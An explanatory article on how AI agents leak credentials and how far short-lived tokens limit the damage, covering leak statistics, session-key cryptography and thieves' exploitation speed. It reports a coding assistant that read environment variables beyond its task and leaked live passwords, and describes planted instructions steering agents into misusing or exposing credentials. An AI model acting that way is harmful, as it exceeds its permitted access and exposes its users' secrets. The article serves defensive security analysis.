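# Short-lived and single-use credentials for AI agents: how far they limit the damage from a leak

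## Agent credentials and how they leak

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks by using other software. It reads files, queries databases, sends messages and runs code, often over many steps and with little supervision. Much of that software belongs to somebody else and requires a login, so the agent presents a credential, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that the caller may do what it asks. Agents have more ways to leak credentials than ordinary programs do, because they copy text between places so freely. Security engineers usually advise issuing credentials that expire soon or work only once, so that a stolen one is of little use. How well this works depends on how an agent uses its credentials and how a thief exploits them.

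### How an agent calls a service

A language model only produces text, so the program around it has to open web connections and carry out any other actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange between them into five steps. The program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, naming a tool and its inputs. The program runs the code for that tool, then sends the result back to the model. The model then returns either an answer or another tool call.

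For example, a small company's coding agent might need one credential for GitHub, where the company keeps its code in a private repository, and another for the provider that runs the model and charges by use. When an engineer asks why the login test fails, the agent program sends the question to the model provider with the provider credential attached. The model replies with a request to read the test file. The program fetches the GitHub credential from storage and attaches it to a web request for the file. GitHub checks the credential and returns the file. The program then sends the file's text to the model, using the provider credential again. A long task can repeat these steps hundreds of times.

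The model chose the file, but it never needed either credential in its input. Whether they end up there anyway depends on how the program is written, and many developers have written it carelessly.

### What the service checks

The agent's credential for the model provider is an API key, a fixed secret string that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. An API (application programming interface) is the means by which programs use a service. The owner copies the key from the provider's website, pastes it into the agent's settings and may then forget about it. The key usually works until someone revokes it, which means cancelling it before it expires. If it has no expiry date, only revocation stops it from working.

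Suppose the agent instead has an access token for GitHub. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a service accepts for a stated set of actions. The term comes from OAuth, the standard by which a user gives one program limited access to an account at another service. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the next version of OAuth, gives every access token a lifetime, which is the time from issue to expiry, and a scope, which is the set of actions and resources it permits. In its example, a program that only needs to read a user's data asks for a read-only token, which cannot be used to change anything. The issuer, the service that checks a caller's identity and hands out credentials, sets the lifetime and scope when it creates the token. The coding agent's token might allow it to read one repository for one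 hour.

Access tokens commonly last an hour. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, recommended lifetimes of an hour or less because a short life reduces the impact of a leak. But some credentials with "access token" in their name can last much longer. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a personal access token can do whatever its owner can do, except what its scopes or permissions exclude. GitHub lets the newer, fine-grained ones last indefinitely unless a policy forbids it, and a token that never expires behaves like an API key.

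Both of the agent's credentials are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, with no further proof. The program sends the token in the header of its web request. Under the rules that Jones and Hardt set out, the service refuses a token that is malformed, expired or revoked, or whose scope is too narrow for the request. Otherwise, it carries out the request. None of these checks identifies the sender, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from a thief who has copied the agent's token.

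### Three ways to lose control of a credential

People use the word "leak" for three rather different events.

The simplest way for a credential to leak is for someone else to read a copy of it somewhere its owner never meant it to be. With ordinary software, this usually happens when a programmer publishes source code that contains a key. Agents add more places where a key can end up. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) traces what happens when a user pastes a key into a conversation with an agent. The key enters the conversation history, and from there it can pass into logs, the agent's long-term memory, code the agent writes and error messages. Most of these stores are designed to keep text and return it later, which makes them unsuitable for secrets.

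Credentials also leak through configuration files. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve a command and tell the agent not to ask again. The tool then saves the approval, including any password or key in the command. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories. Sometimes the agent finds the credentials by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords.

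Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, have measured some of these routes. A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace, searched them for suspicious handling of credentials, ran the 3,156 suspects in a sealed environment stocked with fake credentials and watched where the fakes went. They confirmed 520 leaky skills, about 3% of the sample. Carelessness explained 437 of these, and in that group the commonest fault by a wide margin (1,007 of 1,371 separate problems) was debugging output. A programmer prints a token to the screen to see whether the login works and forgets to remove the line. On the programmer's own screen that does little harm. But agent software captures whatever a tool prints and feeds it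 to the model, so the token now sits in the conversation, where a simple question can bring it out again. I

n one skill for Google's office software, the printed line held both an access token and a refresh token, the longer-lived credential that a program uses only to obtain new access tokens. This is exposure and not yet theft, since a thief still has to reach the conversation or its logs.

Chen and colleagues also found 107 skills with secrets written directly into their files. Developers removed many of these after a warning, but deleting a secret does not revoke it, and the same strings remained in more than 50 forks, the independent copies that other users had made of the repositories.

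A compromised machine is a worse loss, because the attacker can run code where the agent runs and read whatever the agent can read. In November 2025, a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through poisoned packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Installing one of them started a search of the machine for secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the campaign took 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, and that at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically, rather than personal computers. Malicious code can also arrive in the skills added to an agent. Of the skills that Chen and colleagues examined, 83 were deliberately malicious, including one that advertised weather forecasts but secretly sent the user's credential file to an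 attacker.

An attacker who finds a token in an old log has only that token, but one whose code is still running on the agent's machine can wait for the next token and take that too. An attacker who searches the machine once and leaves has only the tokens copied during that search.

An attacker who steers an agent can use its credential without obtaining it. The attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, the model proposes the call that the attacker wants, and the program attaches the credential as it does to every other call. The service accepts the call because the token is valid and the action is within its scope. Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent holding no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that it has permission to perform. They work for Corvic AI, whose product is a vault that adds credentials to requests outside the agent's reach. They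 scored eight threats, on a scale that runs to 25, with and without the vault. With the vault, the score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for planted instructions fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for excessive permissions from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but their account of the vault's limits is easier to believe because it runs against their employer's interest.

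In tests by Chen and colleagues, 237 skills behaved properly under ordinary prompts but exposed fake credentials when the material they processed contained hostile instructions. So an attacker who steers an agent that can see its own token may soon have a copy of that token too.

### How many credentials leak

The most widely quoted figures come from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets and so benefits when people worry about them. Its yearly report counts hardcoded secrets, which are credentials written directly into a file instead of fetched when the program runs. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

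GitGuardian scans public commits as they appear. It uses pattern matching to find credentials with a recognisable format, such as keys that begin with a fixed prefix, and machine learning to find passwords and other strings without one. A further filter removes text that only looks like a secret. The total is sensitive to changes in these tools. Kenney and colleagues quote GitGuardian's original figure for 2024, 23,770,171, published a year earlier. In the new edition, GitGuardian revised that figure to about 21 million after rerunning its improved filter over past data. The 34% rise is measured against the revised figure; against the original, it would be about 21%. The revised comparison is probably fairer, since both years went through the same filter.

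Public commits also grew by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets in them, so the average commit was slightly less likely to leak a secret than a year before. The total rose because people, and increasingly their agents, published much more code. GitGuardian reports that commits written with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at about twice the general rate over the year, with a peak in August, though by December their rate had fallen to that of commits by humans alone.

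GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81%. These include the model-provider keys that coding agents use. Some of the growth may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, and acknowledges that some keys it would once have filed as generic are now listed under a specific provider. But some of the growth is clearly real, because the total includes 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider little known outside the field before 2025.

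The third count is the one most closely related to agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, which users typically list in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub. It attributes this partly to official setup guides, several of which show readers how to paste a key into a file that later goes into the repository. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of the secrets (8.8%) worked when it detected them. The true number could be higher, because it has no automatic test for many kinds of credential.

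All three figures cover only credentials leaked on public GitHub. They leave out conversation logs, agents' memories and private repositories, where GitGuardian's data show secrets to be far more common (32.2% of internal repositories had at least one, against 5.6% of public ones). They also exclude steered agents, which leave no string for a scanner to find. The figures don't count thefts either. A key in a public file does harm only if someone finds it while it still works, and GitGuardian's retests show that many keys keep working for years.

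The damage a thief can do with a working credential depends on how long it lasts, how many times the service will accept it and what it permits. The owner can limit all three. Which of these limits reduce the damage, and do they still help when an attacker controls the agent's machine or manipulates the agent, rather than only holding a leaked copy of the credential?

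## How session keys limit exposure in cryptography

Much of the case for short-lived credentials comes from cryptography, where it has long been common to change keys frequently so that each one protects only a little data. Two computers can communicate privately by sharing a secret key, which the sender uses to scramble readable data into ciphertext and the receiver uses to recover the original. The computers usually agree on a new key, called a session key, for each conversation and destroy it afterwards rather than keep it for years.

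*Key Establishment Protocols*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996), gives four reasons for using session keys. An attacker trying to break a key by cryptanalysis has less ciphertext to work with. A stolen key exposes less data and covers a shorter period. A server with many clients does not have to store a key for each of them for years, because it creates keys when it needs them. A problem in one session or application does not spread to the others.

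Credential designers borrow mainly the argument about theft. The argument about ciphertext has no obvious counterpart for credentials, since nobody works out an API key by studying what it has encrypted. But it has an exact formula, which shows how much an engineer can gain by dividing the same work among many keys.

Both arguments are reasons to set a cryptoperiod, which is a limit on the use of a cryptographic key. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as a span of time but add that some organisations set it as a maximum amount of data. A session key's cryptoperiod is one session.

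### How much data one key can protect

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts web traffic, including the requests in which agents send their credentials. Much of this traffic relies on AES, a block cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits (16 bytes). In GCM, the mode that TLS uses, the program uses AES to encrypt a counter rather than the message itself. This produces a stream of random-looking blocks, and the program combines each one with a block of the message.

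Under one key, AES never turns two different inputs into the same output, so no block of the stream ever repeats, whereas a truly random stream would occasionally repeat a block. An attacker who knows some of the messages can work out parts of the stream, and a very long stretch with no repeats is some evidence that a cipher produced it.

Cryptographers call the strength of this evidence the attacker's advantage. It measures how much better than a blind guess the attacker can do at telling the ciphertext from random noise. Among σ blocks there are about σ²/2 pairs, and in a random stream each pair would match with probability 1/2^128. The advantage is therefore at most about

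σ²/2 × 1/2^128 = σ²/2^129

Because of the square, ten times as much data gives the attacker a hundred times the advantage. Now suppose the sender splits the σ blocks evenly over m keys. Each key protects σ/m blocks, and the advantages add up to

m × (σ/m)²/2^129 = (1/m) × σ²/2^129

Splitting the data evenly across m keys divides the attacker's total advantage by m. For example, a company might copy 17.6 terabytes, or 2^40 blocks, to another site. Under one key, the advantage is 2^80/2^129 = 2^-49, or about one in 560 trillion. With 1,024 keys, each key protects 2^30 blocks and contributes 2^-69, for a total of 2^-59.

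These chances are tiny, and an attacker who can tell ciphertext from noise is far from being able to read it. Cryptographers still want a wide margin because an attacker can watch many connections, and the small chances add up.

The TLS standard turns this into a rule. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets a limit of 2^24.5 full-size records (about 24 million) for AES-GCM. A record is the unit in which TLS sends data, and a full one holds 2^14 bytes, or 2^10 blocks. The limit is therefore 2^34.5 blocks, and the formula gives

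(2^34.5)²/2^129 = 2^69/2^129 = 2^-60

The limit is about 389 gigabytes. A server sending at 10 gigabits per second would reach it in just over five minutes.

Rescorla states the safety margin as roughly 2^-57, eight times larger than the 2^-60 from the simple formula. Rescorla's figure covers authenticated encryption as a whole, including attackers who try to forge records as well as those who study them. The simple formula leaves out forgery, which is probably why its result is smaller.

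The analysis goes back to *Limits on Authenticated Encryption Use in TLS* (Luykx and Paterson, 2016), which derived limits from existing security proofs while the standard's designers were debating whether TLS needed a way to change keys in the middle of a connection. The designers added one. The current edition of the standard requires a program to close the connection or switch to a new key before reaching the limit. The previous edition, from 2018, only recommended the switch, in its section *Limits on Key Usage*.

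Counting records works as a shortcut for TLS because large transfers mostly use full records, but it works badly for software that sends small packets. OpenVPN's *Trigger renegotiation of data key if getting close to the AEAD usage*, a proposed change to a program for building encrypted tunnels, explains that assuming every packet is the largest possible size would force a new key after only about 24 gigabytes of ordinary traffic. The developers therefore chose to count the actual packets and blocks.

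Some ciphers hardly need a limit on how much data one key encrypts. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative to AES-GCM in TLS, Rescorla notes that the record counter would run out before the data reached an unsafe amount. A connection that uses this cipher still benefits from changing keys, but only because someone might steal a key.

### Re-keying

A program that has used up a key can derive the next one from a secret it already holds, a technique called re-keying. *Increasing the Lifetime of a Key* (Abdalla and Bellare, 2000) compared two ways of doing this and showed that both let a system protect more data than a single key could.

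In the parallel method, a program derives every working key directly from a master key, which never encrypts messages. The program feeds the master key and the number 1 into a one-way function to get the first working key, the master key and the number 2 to get the second, and so on. In the serial method, the program computes a working key and the next secret from the current secret, then deletes the current secret. Rescorla describes key changes in TLS 1.3 as a form of the serial method.

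The gain is largest for older ciphers with 64-bit blocks, where the formula becomes σ²/2^65. Under one key, the advantage reaches one half after 2^32 blocks, which is only 34 gigabytes. Smyshlyaev (2019), in *Re-keying Mechanisms for Symmetric Keys*, calls the maximum safe amount a "key lifetime", even though he measures it in data. An attack called Sweet32 showed that the danger for 64-bit ciphers is practical. If the program instead changes keys every 21 megabytes, it can send about 56 terabytes before the advantages add up to one half, roughly 1,600 times as much data. (This ignores the small cost of deriving the keys.)

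The IRTF (Internet Research Task Force) draft of Smyshlyaev's document gives another reason to re-key, which is to limit side-channel attacks. These attacks measure something physical, such as a chip's power consumption, while the chip uses a key. Changing keys often leaves the attacker fewer measurements for each key.

Using more keys also gives an attacker more targets. Suppose a million connections begin with the same counter value and the same predictable first block. An attacker can guess a key, encrypt that block once and compare the result with all million ciphertexts, so each guess has a million chances of success. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) therefore gives separate limits for one key and for many keys. TLS prevents this attack by mixing a secret value, different for each connection, into the counter, so the attacker has to test each connection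 separately. Even without that protection, a correct guess would expose only one of the million connections.

### What a stolen key opens

For a system with a modern cipher, key theft is usually the larger worry. Barker and Barker point out that breaking into a computer to get a key may take less time and money than a cryptographic attack, and they chose their suggested cryptoperiods mainly on that basis. They consider a one-year period safer than a two-year one mostly because somebody is more likely to gain access to the key in two years than in one.

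Suppose two offices exchange encrypted traffic all year, and an attacker records all of it. If the offices use one key for the whole year, the attacker can steal it in December and read everything back to January. If they change keys every hour, one stolen key exposes only one of the year's 8,760 hours of traffic.

This bound limits the damage from each stolen key, but a thief may steal many keys. Menezes and colleagues distinguish a one-time insider, who obtains secrets at a single moment, from a permanent insider, who has continual access. An intruder who copies the key from an office computer's memory and leaves can read one hour of the year. One who stays for a week collects 168 keys and can read about 1.9% of the year, and one who stays all year can read everything. Similarly, an attacker who finds a token in an old log resembles the one-time insider, while one whose code is still running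 on an agent's machine resembles the permanent insider.

The average loss also depends on how likely each key is to leak. Suppose each hourly key has the same probability p of leaking as a single yearly key. The expected share of the year's traffic that leaks is then 8,760 × p × 1/8,760 = p, the same as with the yearly key. The losses would come in smaller pieces, which is still useful, but hourly keys reduce the average only if each one is less likely to leak than the yearly key. That is often true, because a thief must have access during the hour that the key exists.

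Barker and Barker warn that changing keys more often can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute them by hand, since every change is another chance to make a mistake. In that situation, they think a few well-controlled changes may be better than many careless ones. They also note that frequent changes can interrupt service if the replacement process is error-prone.

The figure of one hour in 8,760 assumes that traffic is even. If the offices send a tenth of the year's data in one overnight backup, the key for that hour decrypts a tenth of the data. Barker and Barker take volume into account, recommending a period of about a day or a week for keys that encrypt large volumes of traffic quickly and accepting up to two years for smaller volumes. For stored data, they recommend limiting each key by the amount of data it encrypts instead of by time, and give a single file or disk sector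 as an example.

### How a master key can undo the split

Hourly keys have to come from somewhere, and the way the offices produce them can make the one-hour bound worthless.

In the simplest scheme, both offices hold a long-term key. Every hour, one office picks a random session key, encrypts it under the long-term key and sends it to the other. The session keys are unrelated, so stealing one reveals nothing about the rest. But the attacker has recorded the messages that carried them, and if he later steals the long-term key, he can decrypt all 8,760 session keys and read the whole year's traffic. Menezes and colleagues say that schemes of this sort "fail completely" if someone compromises the long-term key.

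Deriving working keys from a master key instead of sending them doesn't protect them if the master key is kept and then stolen. With parallel re-keying, a thief who has the master key can compute every working key, past and future.

Serial re-keying does better because the function runs in only one direction. A program that holds this hour's secret can compute the next hour's but not the previous hour's. If the program has deleted the old secrets, a thief who breaks in today cannot read yesterday's traffic. But Rescorla warns that an attacker who learns one traffic secret can compute every later one on that connection. If the offices kept one connection open all year, a thief who took the secret halfway through could read the remaining 4,380 hours of traffic.

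The offices can protect earlier sessions even when the long-term key is stolen by using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others are watching. The computers share two public numbers, g and p. One picks a random secret a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder when g^a is divided by p). The other picks a random secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b but cannot feasibly compute g^(ab) from them. The computers use their long-term keys only to sign the exchange, so each can confirm the other's identity. They then erase a and b, and they erase the session key when the session ends.

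Menezes and colleagues define perfect forward secrecy, also called "break-backward protection", as the property that compromising long-term keys does not compromise past session keys. A thief who later steals the long-term signing key therefore cannot use it to decrypt old traffic. TLS 1.3 provides forward secrecy when both sides use fresh Diffie-Hellman values for each connection, but not in the one mode that derives session keys only from a secret the two sides already share.

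Forward secrecy doesn't protect future sessions from a thief who has the signing key, because the thief can impersonate one office and agree on session keys with the other.

| How the offices get hourly keys | What the thief steals halfway through the year | Hours the thief can read from the year's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| A random key each hour, sent under a long-term key | One session key | 1 |
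| A random key each hour, sent under a long-term key | The long-term key | 8,760 |
| Each secret computed from the last, with old secrets erased | The current secret | 4,380 |
| A fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange each hour, signed with a long-term key | One session key | 1 |
| A fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange each hour, signed with a long-term key | The signing key | 0, but the thief can impersonate an office from then on |

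For long connections, the remedy is to run a new Diffie-Hellman exchange from time to time. Tschofenig (2026), in *Extended Key Update*, proposes a way for TLS to do this without closing the connection. A thief who had copied one secret would then have to steal again after each exchange. Rescorla calls one-time key theft static and repeated key theft dynamic. Dynamic theft is harder and gives the owner more chances to notice.

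### Four conditions for the bound

Exposure from one stolen key is limited to one hour of the 8,760 in a year only if four conditions hold, and a system can use session keys without meeting them.

To limit the damage from a leak, one session key must not reveal another, and the schemes above differ mainly in how well they meet this requirement. The number of keys matters much less than whether a thief can use one key to get the next, or a master key to get all of them.

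Owners must erase old keys. Rescorla observes that a program that fails to erase a temporary key has in effect created another long-term key that needs protection. Barker and Barker note that ordinary deletion may leave the data recoverable until the computer has overwritten it several times, and that keys kept in memory for a long time can leave a physical trace there. Keys can also survive in backups and logs. Erasure is what mainly protects recorded traffic. The end of the cryptoperiod does very little by itself, because any surviving copy of the key can still decrypt the traffic from that period.

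The claim that a thief with one key out of 8,760 has about 0.011% of the value also assumes that the loss is proportional to the data encrypted under the key. This is roughly true for a stream of similar messages, but not when one message is worth far more than the others. If an administrator's password was sent during the stolen hour, the thief can log in with it and may reach much more than that hour's traffic.

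The limit on exposure also assumes that the thief can only read messages. That is true once a session has finished, because the other side no longer accepts messages under that key. It may not hold during a live session. An AES-GCM key both encrypts records and authenticates them, so a thief who has the current key and controls the network can insert their own records.

The Needham-Schroeder protocol of 1978 shows the danger of letting a session key also prove identity. In the protocol, a trusted server gives Alice a new session key for talking to Bob, along with a sealed message that only Bob can open, containing the same key and Alice's name. Alice forwards the sealed message to Bob. He opens it, tests her by encrypting a random number under the session key, and accepts her if she answers correctly.

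Bob cannot tell how old the sealed message is. A thief who recorded it and much later learns that one session key can resend the message to Bob, pass the test and pose as Alice, as many times as the thief likes. The leaked key therefore lets the thief start new conversations, when it should have exposed only the finished one.

Kerberos, a widely used successor, puts an expiry time inside the sealed message, which it calls a ticket. Bob checks his clock and refuses a ticket that has expired, so a thief can impersonate Alice only until then. Menezes and colleagues describe this as limiting the exposure to a fixed time interval. Like an access token, a ticket lets its holder do things, so it may not meet the conditions that make the one-hour bound work.

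### Keys that sign and authenticate

Barker and Barker set separate periods of use for keys used for authentication rather than encryption, for reasons that have little to do with how much data the keys protect.

A private signing key, which puts a digital signature on documents or software, has a suggested period of use of one to three years, after which the owner must destroy it. The matching public key can stay in use for several more years to check those signatures. The private key's period is shorter because a thief who has it can sign new documents in the owner's name, whereas the public key only lets a thief check signatures, which anyone may do. Some systems add a trusted timestamp to each signed message so that a checker can confirm it was signed during the private key's period.

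These abilities are harder to separate when both sides use the same secret key to authenticate data. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes it to check for a match. Barker and Barker suggest making new codes for no more than two years and checking old ones for no more than three years after that. But a key that can check a code can also make one, so someone who steals the key in its fourth year can alter an old record and compute a valid code for it. Barker and Barker say each item of very sensitive information may need its own key.

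A service can verify a caller's identity by sending a random challenge, which the caller signs with a private key. The service checks the signature immediately. Nobody needs to check it again years later, so the public and private keys can usually be retired together after one or two years.

A key should have only one job, partly because different jobs can require keeping the key for different lengths of time. Barker and Barker give the example of a key pair used both to decrypt incoming keys and to sign documents. The owner may need to keep the private key for years to read old data, but should destroy it promptly to prevent forged signatures.

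A signing key can last three years, while a key that encrypts heavy traffic should last a day or a week, even though a stolen signing key can do more harm. This is partly because signing doesn't build up a store of secret data for a thief to open, and partly because Barker and Barker expect people to guard their important keys more carefully. An organisation that keeps its signing key in an ordinary file doesn't meet that expectation, so it can't count on having three years.

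The closest match to an agent's credentials is what Barker and Barker call an authorization key, which is used to prove permission to use a resource. They suggest using such a key for at most two years, and say the right period depends on which resources it protects, the holder's role and how well the holder protects the key. They don't list data volume as a factor for these keys.

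## What an expiry time does to a stolen credential

Barker and Barker would let an authorization key last up to two years, whereas an access token commonly lasts an hour. Either way, a stolen copy stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft. How much the shorter lifetime helps the owner depends mostly on how quickly the thief acts.

### The usable window

Suppose a credential has a lifetime L, and a thief gets a copy at a random moment during that lifetime, with every moment equally likely. The thief then needs a time A to find the copy, recognise it as a credential and make the first call with it.

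At the moment of the leak, the credential has somewhere between 0 and L left to run, and every value in that range is equally likely. The copy is useful only if more than A is left. When A is shorter than L, the probability of that is

(L − A)/L = 1 − A/L

If the copy does work, the time the thief has with it ranges evenly from 0 to L − A, so it averages (L − A)/2. The usable window is the time between the thief's first possible use of the credential and the moment it stops working. Its expected length over all leaks is the probability times the average:

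(1 − A/L) × (L − A)/2 = (L − A)²/(2L)

If A is longer than L, the thief always arrives too late and the window is zero.

For example, suppose a token lasts 15 minutes and a thief needs 8 minutes after a leak to start using it. The thief succeeds only if the token leaks in its first 7 minutes, which happens 47% of the time. A successful thief can use the token for 3.5 minutes on average, so the average usable time over all leaks is about 1.6 minutes.

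The table gives the results for delays of 1 and 8 minutes, which are close to what recent tests have found.

| Lifetime | Chance it still works, thief needs 1 minute | Expected window | Chance it still works, thief needs 8 minutes | Expected window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 1.6 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 6.5 minutes | 47% | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 98% | 29 minutes | 87% | 23 minutes |
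| 1 year | almost 100% | 182.5 days | almost 100% | 182.5 days |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from a year to an hour barely changes the chance that a fast thief gets in, but it shortens the expected window of access from half a year to half an hour, a factor of about 9,000. For half of all thefts to fail outright, the lifetime can be no more than twice the thief's delay. That means a lifetime of 2 minutes against the faster thief and 16 minutes against the slower one.

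The formula assumes that tokens leak at random moments, but some leak as soon as they are issued. Chen and colleagues found skills that print a token as soon as they log in. The thief's window is then L − A, because the token has its full lifetime left. A thief who needs 8 minutes gets 52 minutes from a one-hour token instead of an average of 23, and a thief who needs 1 minute always has time to use a five-minute token.

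The formula also leaves out revocation, which shortens the window, and renewal, which can lengthen it if the leak stays open or the thief can request new tokens directly. It measures time rather than harm, and some thieves can do more harm in a minute than others do in a month.

### How quickly thieves use what they find

Researchers measure A by leaking credentials on purpose and waiting for somebody to use them. Most leak keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, where a thief can run up bills or copy data.

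Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) simulates the accidental exposure of private repositories. Codatus put a working AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made them public in five groups of 15, each for a different period from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The earliest action came 6 minutes after a repository became public, and most first visits came at about 8 minutes. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

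Outsiders used the keys 139 times, but 126 of those uses came from a single operation on two rented machines. It used keys from 32 repositories, and only to check with AWS whether they worked. The figure of 8 minutes may largely reflect how often this one operation looks for new repositories. Only one visitor went further, listing the servers and databases in the account behind the key. In 38 cases, the key was used after Codatus had made the repository private again. Codatus is building a product that warns companies when a repository becomes public, so it has an interest in alarming results.

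Codatus measured time from when the repository became public. Other researchers have measured it from when a thief reads the credential, which leaves out the time the thief spent searching for it.

*Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a decoy AI server that researchers ran for five days in May 2026, with AWS keys in the settings files where AI applications often keep them. In six cases, a thief read a key and made the first call to AWS with it 30 to 105 seconds later. In the earliest case, one machine copied the key and another, running different software, used it less than 50 seconds later, too fast for a person to have done by hand. A seventh key went unused for 37 minutes, perhaps because the thief processed stolen keys in batches.

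One of these thieves spent the six minutes after the first call trying storage, email and notification services in turn, apparently to see what the key allowed. Those six minutes would just fit inside the expected window of a 15-minute token.

The most recent figures are shorter still. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that thieves collected 52 sets of temporary AWS credentials from three decoy servers in late August and early September 2026. The thieves' script also looked for the settings files of several coding agents. A machine in Tokyo on 29 August and another in Brussels on 3 September each tried stolen credentials on Amazon's service for running AI models ten seconds after the credentials were created. AWS refused these calls only because hrbrmstr had set up the decoys to be useless.

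The decoys created each set of credentials when the thief asked for it, so the thief had each set as soon as it was issued. Even a five-minute lifetime would have left the thief 4 minutes and 50 seconds to use it.

How much an expiry time helps depends on how the agent's credential leaks. Malicious code on the agent's machine can take a token directly, so the attacker will probably use it within seconds. A key that an agent commits to a public repository may go unused for a few minutes. A token in a private log could go unread for months, and a short-lived one would expire long before anyone saw it.

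Older tests conflict on where leaked keys are used fastest. In 2024, the security company Clutch leaked AWS keys on code-sharing sites, software libraries and forums. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that thieves used the keys from GitHub and Docker Hub (a library of packaged programs) within minutes and those from Reddit and GitLab after one to five days, but never used those from npm. In an earlier test by Cybenari, whose figures appear in ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*, npm was the fastest, at under 60 seconds, and Docker Hub the slowest, at 6.9 days. The results probably depended on which thieves were scanning each site at the time, so neither ranking is very reliable.

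A thief may also collect a credential long before first using it. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center put keys on an ordinary website, days passed before anyone tried them, while keys on GitHub drew attempts within minutes. The researcher warned that a program might have collected the website's keys much earlier than they were tested.

A thief's first call with a stolen credential is often only a check that it works, and a serious attack can follow much later. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as summarised by Hive Security, found a median of 95 days between a credential leak and the ransomware attack that followed, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment. Some of that delay may come from thieves selling credentials to other criminals. A credential that lasts less than 95 days would expire before an attack that came that late, though the thief could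 use it before then to get longer-lasting access.

### How long keys last without an expiry date

When a key has no expiry date, owners often leave it working for years after a leak.

Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 leaked AWS keys on 10 August 2026 and found that 88% still worked, according to its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026). Over the previous four years, its scanners had collected 64,024 different keys from old code, AI training datasets, software packages and build logs, and had confirmed that each key worked when they first found it. The recheck covered only the keys for which Truffle had the complete credential.

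The 88% is therefore the share of keys that still worked later, among those that worked when Truffle found them. It leaves out keys that owners cancelled before Truffle scanned for them, so the share of all leaked keys that still work must be lower. It also combines keys found in 2022 with keys found that same month, so it doesn't show how quickly keys stop working.

The median age was 1,831 days, or about five years, among the 2,903 working keys with a known creation date. AWS gave that date only if the key's permissions allowed it, so these keys may differ from the rest. A key created in 2021 can leak in 2026, so the fact that only 25 of these keys were less than 30 days old doesn't support Truffle's conclusion that almost none had leaked recently.

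Many owners may not care. Among the accounts whose bills Truffle could read, the median spending in July was three cents, and Truffle thinks the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account. Truffle published the study to launch a tool that shows what a leaked key can reach.

GitGuardian tracked a group of secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026. Only about one in twelve of the secrets still working in January 2025 stopped working over the following year.

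A chart on GitGuardian's website appears to show that 66% of the secrets leaked in 2023 still worked when they were checked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. If that reading is right, owners cancel nearly a quarter of leaked secrets within about a year and few of the others after that.

GitGuardian doesn't say how many secrets it retested, and it can only retest the kinds it can check automatically. Kenney and colleagues treat GitGuardian's yearly count of leaks as a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and the retest deserves the same caution. Still, GitGuardian's explanation is plausible. Developers copy a key into build systems, repositories and packaged software, and replacing it breaks anything that still uses a copy they forgot, so many teams leave the old key in place.

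Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found something similar on ordinary websites. *Keys on Doormats* examined about 10 million sites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. From old copies of the same pages, the researchers estimated that the credentials had been public for 12 months on average. They then emailed the owners and checked the credentials every day for two weeks, and a final time on day 172.

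The warnings led to more credentials being taken off websites than being disabled. In two weeks, the number on display fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that worked fell only from 1,175 to 865. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removing the key from the page was enough. On day 172, 660 credentials still worked, or 56% of the original 1,175, and the number on display had risen again to 1,019, probably because some owners republished keys by accident. Most of the emails went to general addresses such as security@ and info@, so the right person may not have read every one.

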